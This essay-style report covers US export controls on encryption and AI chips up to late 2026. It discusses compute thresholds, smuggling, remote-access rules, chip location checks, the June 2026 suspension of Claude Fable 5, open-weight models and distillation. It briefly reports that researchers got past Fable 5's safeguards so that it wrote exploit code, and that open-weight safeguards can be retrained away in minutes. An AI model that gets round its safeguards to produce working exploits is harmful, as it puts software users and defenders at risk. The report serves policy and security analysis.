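The United States still controls encryption exports in 2026, although most people who buy or write software never notice. Military ciphers remain on the munitions list. The Commerce Department's list still covers most products that encrypt data with keys longer than 56 bits, but broad exceptions let companies export nearly all of them without applying for an individual licence, and companies can classify many ordinary products themselves. Since 2021, developers who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

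The rules are stricter for equipment that protects large networks, for some specialised products and for codebreaking tools. Companies generally must submit these for review before export, and may need a licence to sell them to governments outside a list of friendly countries. Exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea face much tighter limits. The strictest civilian controls apply mostly to products that fairly few companies make and whose buyers the seller can identify, as was true of cipher machines in 1980.

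## What export controls on AI chips hold on to

AI chips only partly fit this description. Very few companies can make them, but many chips pass through resellers, and the maker may not know who ends up using them. Still, officials who license chips have an advantage they lost with encryption software, because each chip that gets past the controls adds only one chip to the supply abroad. Once a single copy of PGP had left the country, it could be copied for everyone there.

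### Four properties of compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people. Governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies supply it.

Compute is detectable mainly because AI developers use so much of it in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Large data centres cover several football fields and need building permits and power connections. By one estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite, only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellite images show the buildings but can't show what the chips inside are computing. Chips in transit are also much harder to detect, because a server with eight of them fits in a crate, as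 a cipher machine did.

Excludability matters most for the comparison with encryption. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, even by unplugging it, and while one person uses its capacity nobody else can. Neither is true of a published algorithm. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Officials can also count chips and look up their speed. With encryption software, they could check a program's key length but could not count the copies.

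Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months, while the compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over five years, training compute grew about a thousandfold and compute per dollar grew four- to sixfold, so the leading developers had to spend roughly 200 times as much. At that pace, a country that gets one big shipment of chips past the controls needs a much bigger one a few years later to keep up.

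### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, usually from Nvidia. A factory prints the design onto silicon with machines that project tiny patterns using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The finished processor goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell build the packages into servers, and data centres connect thousands of those. A handful of companies dominate most of these steps:

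| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Making advanced chips for other companies | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all in 2025 |
| Designing graphics processors for data centres | Nvidia (US) | More than 90% in the early 2020s |
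| Renting out computing capacity, outside China | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | Most of the market |

Some of these figures are several years old, and Nvidia's share leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. But TSMC makes those chips too, so competition among designers has done little to spread out the manufacturing. New suppliers can't appear quickly. ASML needed decades and billions of dollars to develop EUV machines.

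Two of the most important companies in the table are not American. The US government had no legal authority over Hagelin, but today it claims jurisdiction over many chips made abroad, on the grounds that the factories use American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the office that licensed encryption in the 1990s, widened this claim again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The claim works as long as the factories need the American technology. It also gives the government power over the chipmaking machines that a country would need to produce its own chips. The bureau has controlled these machines since 2022.

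Supply is much less concentrated after the chips leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how some customers buy from Nvidia and others from server makers or resellers. A few big distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it plans to divert them. They must ask questions if something looks suspicious, and may not deliberately avoid information. This gives export control a weaker hold than it had around 1980, when a cipher machine maker knew that its customer was a foreign ministry.

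### How the rules measure a chip

The first rule, in October 2022, caught chips that calculated fast and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. It stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 to China, so the company designed two variants, the A800 and H800, that complied with it, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). A year later the bureau dropped the test for data exchange. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out two measures in its place:

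- Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the multiplication makes the two comparable.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

A data-centre chip is above the main line if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, the calculation goes like this:

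1. Nvidia advertises about 1,980 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in the data. Officials ignore the shortcut, which leaves half, about 990 trillion.
2. Multiplying 990 by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800.
3. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. If the results differed, the higher one would count.
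4. The chip has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

The H200 is therefore at more than three times both limits. The density test is meant for smaller chips. A chip the size of the H200 with a TPP of exactly 4,800 would have a density of about 5.9. A chip half that size, built equally well, would have a TPP of only 2,400 but the same density.

Nvidia's H20, designed for China, does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its density is 2.9. The rule also has a lower band for less powerful chips, which begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density like the H20's. The H20 was 32 points below that threshold, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed one for this chip too.

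Like the export-grade browser, the H20 is a weaker product that an American company made to stay under a published limit. But the export browser already contained the full-strength cipher, while no program can turn an H20 into an H200.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the 2023 rule, it also had to deal with the old encryption controls, because servers and chips often encrypt data. It excluded products above the AI chip limits from the broad exception for encryption products, so nobody can export an AI server on the grounds that it is an encryption device.

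### The rules in December 2026

The United States has mostly tightened the controls since 2022. It added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export controlled chips almost anywhere and to export the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

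The biggest relaxation came on 15 January 2026, when the bureau reopened the Chinese market to the H200 and comparable chips. Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse such a licence, and they now decide case by case. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, more than four times the threshold for control, and if its memory is not too fast. The exporter also has to meet these conditions, among others:

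- American customers must not have to wait longer for their chips because of the sale.
- The exporter may ship China and Macau at most half as many of the chips as it ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States, even if the chips come from a factory in Taiwan.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely.

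The laboratory test resembles the one that mass-market encryption software had to pass from 1992. The cap has no counterpart in the encryption rules.

The latest change concerns data centres outside China. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could therefore legally rent time on one in Malaysia. The bureau filed a rule to restrict this on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect when it was published three days later.

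The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for controlled chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Even at full theoretical speed, that many chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 16-bit operations, the amount of training at which a 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers to report a model. A Chinese company could therefore run finished models abroad on a modest scale under the threshold, but would have little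 room to train one of the largest.

The bureau also tried to cover what happens after the sale. A data centre that later starts serving such customers above the threshold needs a licence. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027, or they risk losing access to future chips. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Exports of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because the bureau thinks resale to China is especially likely there. American companies can still supply their own data centres in those countries if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unused control on model weights.

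For sales that involve China, the position is roughly this:

| Transaction | How officials treat it |
|---|---|
| The newest chips, to China | Licence, which they presume to refuse |
| H200 and similar chips, from the United States to users in China | Licence, case by case, with a cap on volume |
| The same chips, to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country | Licence, which they presume to refuse |
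| Any controlled chips, to a foreign-owned data centre that supplies Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence, case by case |

An odd consequence is that a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting H200s at home than in Malaysia.

The politics behind the November rule were unusual. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. (The administration now officially calls AI "super intelligence".) Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, concluded that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end and that the White House had forced it to publish. If he is right, the department now has to enforce a rule it didn't want, which bodes poorly for enforcement. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within a day, according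 to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

### How much gets through

Smuggling seems to have increased partly because the rules improved. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the 2023 thresholds covered the chips that mattered, and "widespread illegal smuggling" then replaced legal workarounds. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the true number, but the median is large enough to matter, since 140,000 chips would fill seven clusters of the size that Sastry and colleagues describe.

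Some of the smugglers may have worked inside the supply chain. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and accused them of deceiving inspectors. If the charges are true, the case resembles the Toshiba and Kongsberg affair, in which the exporters themselves broke the rules.

Rented access may have been as important as smuggling, and most of it was legal. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. For the United States, renting has an advantage over smuggling because the chips stay in a known building in a country that Washington can pressure. The operator can also cut off a customer at any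 time, while a smuggled chip keeps working for whoever has it.

Chinese companies, above all Huawei, also make AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had reason to prefer a low figure, and output has probably grown since. Huawei had already shown in 2023 that it could get advanced processors made in China, at a level called 7 nanometres. China can't buy EUV machines, but Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that older methods could make high-end chips without them, though considerably less efficiently.

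Legal sales of chips to China could exceed smuggling. Under the January cap, if Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to ship half a million to China, several times the median estimate for smuggling in 2024. The United States would have chosen to give up those chips, but it would at least know how many were sold and to whom.

Each of these leaks adds a finite amount to China's compute, and someone has to pay for it. That was not true of encryption, where the size of the leak hardly mattered. Chinese buyers of compute are more like the Soviet organisations that bid against each other for the same smuggled IBM computer than the programmers who downloaded PGP.

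### A second supplier is not software

China might eventually make as many good AI chips as it wants and sell them to others. American export controls would then lose most of their force. This would be closer to Hagelin's move from Sweden to Switzerland than to what happened to encryption in the 1990s. After Hagelin moved, buyers still needed machines, and whoever had influence over the Swiss factory could decide who got good ones.

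If Huawei became a second Nvidia, control would pass partly to Beijing. Two governments that each controlled a supply of chips could also limit them together, as the members of COCOM tried to do with their technology. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the methods for checking on exported chips could one day help monitor an international agreement on AI. No such agreement was possible for PGP, because no group of governments controlled anything its users needed. AI would escape export control as encryption did only if people could do without special chips and use computers they already own.

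AI chips differ less from encryption software politically. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued to President Trump that selling chips abroad would help American companies against Chinese rivals. American software companies had made much the same case in the 1990s. A government can accept that argument as soon as a foreign competitor looks credible, long before the competitor can meet demand. The January 2026 rule suggests that the US government has already partly accepted it. A rival supplier could therefore lead the government to stop requiring licences for AI chips, even if the chips remained scarce and countable.

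For now, the argument is weaker than it was for encryption. Huawei has to manufacture every chip rather than copy a program, and the controls on chipmaking machines are meant to make manufacturing slow and expensive.

### Checks built into the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several things that export control depends on but officials can't easily do: check who uses a chip after the sale and for what, notice when it moves through a third country, and keep banned customers from getting the same compute through the cloud or from many weaker chips. The controls alone don't give officials these abilities. The bureau is also small for the job. The administration requested $450 million for it for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.

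They therefore looked for checks that could start within about a year and would not need many more officials. Inspectors could visit data centres and compare serial numbers, which works well but takes a lot of labour. Exporters could ask for randomly chosen chips back at short notice. The cheapest effective method on their list uses the speed of light to check where a chip is:

1. A trusted server in a known place, say Singapore, sends the chip a question.
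2. The chip answers with a digital signature that only this chip can produce, and the server measures how long the answer took.
3. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after five milliseconds, the question and the answer together covered at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It can't be in China.

A slow answer proves little, because networks also cause delays, but it gives an inspector a reason to look. The method can use identification functions that chips already have. It doesn't help while chips are in a warehouse, and it would not have caught Megaspeed, whose chips were in Southeast Asia but whose customers were elsewhere. Detecting such cases requires checks on customers, such as audits of how much capacity a cloud company sells and to whom.

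Congress has considered making location checks compulsory. Avellar and Grunewald note that a bill to do this, the Chip Security Act, passed a House committee in March 2026. The bureau could also require the checks as a condition of individual licences.

Other proposals go much further. A design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a security processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, where it could enforce rules about what the chip computes. Some politicians have also suggested a way to disable stolen chips remotely.

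Nvidia objected in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that "kill switches" and back doors would give hackers and hostile governments a way in, citing the Clipper chip as the precedent. The comparison is fair for a remote off switch, because a secret code that could shut down thousands of data centres would tempt hackers at least as much as Clipper's database of keys. It is less fair for location checks, because Clipper let the police listen to conversations, while a chip's signed answer to a server shows only roughly where the chip is.

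Foreign buyers may not care about this distinction. A few days before Reber's article, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. After Crypto AG, a government has reason to suspect American agencies of tampering with equipment, and it has no easy way to confirm that a chip does only what the maker promises.

Clipper failed partly because people distrusted it, but also because they could use PGP instead, on a computer they already had. Someone who wants to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, can't avoid a location check just by switching software. They would need other hardware, either older chips without the check or Huawei's chips, if Huawei has any to sell. For most buyers outside China, both would be worse. Clipper was also voluntary, whereas Congress or the bureau could require location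 checks in every controlled chip that leaves the country.

That could change as Chinese production grows. A requirement that buyers barely notice while Nvidia has no real competitor could drive them away once they can buy a comparable chip without the check. Nvidia would then have a much better case against the requirement in Washington.

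## The parts of AI that already copy like software

An AI developer needs more than chips. Model weights are a file, training methods are knowledge, and a model's answers are text, so all three can leave a country about as easily as PGP did. Chips, electricity and the capacity to run a model can't leave that easily, although people abroad can rent the capacity.

| | How someone abroad gets it | What they still lack |
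|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Download, leak or theft | Chips to run them, and the developer's next version |
| Training methods | Papers, published code, and people who change jobs | Chips and data for their own training |
| Another model's answers | Ordinary customer access | A model to train on the answers, and chips to train it |
| Chips | Shipment, legal or smuggled | A data centre, electricity and the next generation of chips |
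| Running capacity | Rental over the internet | Any say over when the rental ends |
| Electricity | Only from a local grid or power station | Chips to use it |

Methods spread freely because companies often publish them. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot described the design of its new model and promised other programmers code for running it. It estimated that the new design had made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor. A competitor can copy the design for nothing, but needs a cluster of chips to get any benefit from it. (Better methods also reduce the number of chips that a given ability requires, so over time they weaken chip controls.)

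### The 2025 rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put model weights on the Commerce Department's control list. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations, and it exempted published weights. Even at full theoretical speed, 20,000 H200 chips would need about two months to perform that many operations.

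A company could therefore need a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer, but not to post them for the whole world. The 1996 encryption rules, by contrast, still controlled code that anyone could already download. A developer could have escaped the 2025 rule by giving the weights away, as Zimmermann gave away PGP.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before anyone found out how it would work in practice, complaining that it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* By the time the Commerce Department formally abolished the rule in November 2026, it had already used export law against two AI models without relying on the rule.

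### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards blocked many requests about attacking software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding weaknesses in software before attackers did. Customers used both models over the internet and never received the weights.

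Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity, found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government heard about this, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that an "is informed" letter lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without first publishing a rule. The department had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China.

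From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

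The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including several of its own weaker models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the letter took away an ability that foreign users could still get from Moonshot, a Chinese company.

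On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second one. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Some American organisations that run critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI was meanwhile releasing its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, at the government's request.

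The department withdrew its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. It worked technically, since one letter to one company in 2026 ended all use of Fable in an evening. An American official in 1992 could not have switched off the copies of PGP in Milan. A government also has more control over a hosted model than it ever had over a cipher machine, because the model's users have only a connection to it. A foreign ministry that quarrelled with its supplier might lose repairs and spare parts, but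 its cipher machines kept working.

However, the switch was crude, and it cut off Americans and close allies along with everybody else. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, and recommends open-weight models as one of several hedges. Companies saw a sales opportunity. Lawfare reports that a leading Japanese AI lab advertised a model "without the risk of export controls", and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open weights. Every time Washington uses its power over hosted models, it gives foreign customers more reason to choose models that it can't switch off.

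### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter was based on the legally doubtful assumption that letting a foreigner use a model amounts to exporting it. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company exports an item by sending it out of the country. It also exports technology or source code by releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country.

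Giving a foreign employee the weights would probably count as a release. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that a customer who types a question gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The department wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it.

The department had also said in old opinions that remote use is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote use. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as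 China and Russia, yet the letter applied to every foreigner.

The government had two possible replies. One was that a customer can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers, so giving access slowly hands over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to working out a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs and most people receive. An expert can sometimes do this with a lot of effort, but the regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

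Rozenshtein discusses the other reply, that the answers themselves could be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might fit that definition, and an answer clearly reaches the user. This argument seems more promising, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, and the two sides disputed this. The letter also named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

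Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the model's answers were protected information, much as Karn and Bernstein had argued that source code was speech. The department withdrew the order a week later. Its November rule on foreign data centres does not raise the issue of whether a model's answers are protected, because the licence applies to the chips.

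### How far behind open weights are

None of this law helps with an open-weight model that a foreign company has published. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Anyone who downloaded them can keep them and retrain the model to remove its safeguards, whatever Moonshot or either government decides later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites findings by the UK's AI Security Institute that this retraining can take only a few dozen examples and a few minutes.

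K3 was good, but Moonshot itself ranked it behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5, Fable 5 scored 70, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.

The difference was much bigger in hacking, the ability that had worried Washington in June. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best closed models managed to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

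The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the tests, so the results show more capability than the American companies' ordinary customers could use. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so there was no need to switch them off. In one of its ten attempts, K3 completed all 32 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, but a weakly protected small company may not have any either.

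UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers models from before K3, found that the best open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute values this delay because defenders with access to the best closed models can use the time to repair their software. Delay was also one of the two purposes of encryption licensing, but that policy aimed to gain years.

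Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points for general ability, two more than Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. The weights were available by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). These rankings change quickly, since Anthropic alone released several stronger models between June and October.

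Hacking ability rose even faster. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). An unreleased version solved 90.5 percent. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the public version's training data so that it would not extend what freely available models could do. The company said the public version was still behind the best closed models.

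This is a little like the weaker browser Netscape made for export, except that Moonshot chose the limit itself and the limit was mild. Moonshot reported that an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so anyone could get about half of the missing ability by downloading that model.

### What it takes to run the file

K3 is a very large file but easy to copy. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a two-terabyte disk, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download it in about a day and a half.

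Running it is another matter. The weights have to be in the chips' fast memory, and the minimum number of chips follows from their size:

1. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, that makes 11.2 trillion bits.
2. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.
3. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them have 1.41 terabytes, which is just enough.

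The actual file is bigger than 1.4 terabytes because it uses more than 4 bits for some of the weights. Holding it takes twelve H200s. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for efficient use.

K3 consists mainly of 896 specialised parts called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each small piece of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical summary that comes with the weights, says that each piece uses 104 billion weights, less than 4 percent of the total. This saves a lot of calculation but much less memory, because the next piece may need different experts, so the chips have to keep all of them ready.

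PGP ran on a single home computer, which its users already had, so they needed only the file. People can run smaller AI models at home too, but to use K3 as Moonshot intended, they need to own or rent a small data centre.

That is still not much hardware. The median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, enough for more than 2,000 groups of 64. Under the November threshold, a foreign data centre can provide Chinese companies with about 760 H200s, enough for eleven groups. Chip controls therefore can't stop a well-funded organisation from running K3, but they can limit how many copies it runs at once, and so how many people it can serve or tasks it can give the model. Unlike PGP users, who ran the program on their own computers, K3 users compete for the same capacity.

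### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can copy part of a closed model's ability without ever getting the weights. This method, distillation, works roughly like this:

1. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, as a paying customer would.
2. It collects the answers and may throw out the bad ones.
3. It trains its own model to give similar answers.

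Distillation makes hosted models harder to control than the events of June suggest. Anthropic can end a customer's access at any time, but it can't take back the answers the customer has already saved. To train a model on those answers, the customer still needs chips and a reasonably good starting model, so distillation mostly helps companies that already develop AI models.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek extract Claude's abilities in this way. Anthropic is well placed to notice because it can see what its customers ask. But it is also accusing a competitor, and outsiders can't check its records. Similar test scores are weak evidence of extraction, since two companies can reach the same level independently.

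K3's weakness at hacking may be an indirect clue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain it. This is plausible because American companies block many requests about cyberattacks, and a model can't learn from answers it never receives. If so, safeguards would also slow down copying. But Moonshot could also have put less effort into hacking before July. The October results make a lasting limit from distillation doubtful, because Moonshot raised the score from 33.3 to 81 percent in about three months, even after removing material on cyberattacks. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's general progress to much more additional training, which again takes chips.

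The government has no export rule that fits distillation well. If it treated every answer from a model as an export, it would have to license hundreds of millions of ordinary users to stop a few. The June letter would have kept foreign companies from distilling Fable, but only by stopping everyone else too. Model providers can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Gomes lists further measures, including hidden marks in a model's output that would show where copied text came from, and lawsuits over intellectual property. Both work only after the copying has happened, and an American court judgment may not worry a company in Beijing much.

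### How much weights resemble encryption software

For anyone who wants to use a good model, weights are already much like PGP. Gomes argues that a single country is unlikely to contain files that people everywhere can copy, and cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025 despite the chip controls. An American licensing rule for weights would not have applied to R1 or K3, just as American export rules could not apply to the PGP release from Amsterdam. American companies can keep their own weights private, but this gives them a lead of only months. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier similarly assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind the model at the centre of the June dispute.

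The main reply is that people can use the file only where there are chips to run it. Gomes, who favours open weights, agrees, and therefore wants safeguards in the hardware instead of limits on who may download a model. The big public cloud companies have data centres in only 39 countries, and offer graphics processors in only 30 of them. The United States has about three quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of these chips, and China has about 15 percent. The price of running finished models has fallen quickly, but training a new one at the frontier is still expensive.

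The need for chips in training may be the most important difference between AI models and PGP. Zimmermann's program moved abroad and improved there because volunteers needed only the source code, a computer and spare time. People who download K3 can adapt it cheaply, but they can't build its successor with so little. The next version again came from Moonshot, which needs a lot of hardware, some of it American. Moonshot ran several of K3's published tests on Nvidia's H20s, and in July the White House accused it of also using banned Nvidia chips. If Moonshot and the few companies like it stopped publishing their weights, or their governments told them to stop, the existing copies would keep working. But they would fall further behind every month, because volunteers in Amsterdam or New Zealand couldn't bring them up to date.

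## Whether cheaper AI would loosen the hold of chips

Volunteers could build a successor to K3 if training took far fewer chips, and training keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to sort photographs by what they show, with 93 percent accuracy, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Some of that fall came from chips that do more work per dollar. The rest came from gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that newer methods need less compute to reach the same level of ability. Export controls can keep better chips out of a country, but they can't keep out better methods.

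### How fast training gets cheaper

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles or another standard collection of English text. Their method worked roughly like this:

1. They started from a known formula in which a model's prediction error is about A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The error falls as N or D grows.
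2. They added time to the formula. Each passing year multiplies N and D by fixed factors, as if a newer model were bigger and had read more text than it really had.
3. They fitted the formula to the test results, which gave them the size of those yearly factors.
4. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so multiplying the two factors shows how much compute a year of better methods replaces.

The compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. This estimate is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 2 to 22 months in the conference version of their paper.

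Anson Ho, the first author, has since criticized the estimate in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. He points out that the formula treats all companies as equally efficient at any given time, which they clearly aren't. He mentions an argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower because of this. The estimate also leaves out the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason through a problem before answering.

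The other common method, which needs no formula, is to pick a level of ability and look at how much less compute each new model used to reach it. But few models reach the same level, and companies rarely disclose their compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how misleading a comparison of just two models can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and had used about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, efficiency would improve 244 million-fold a year.

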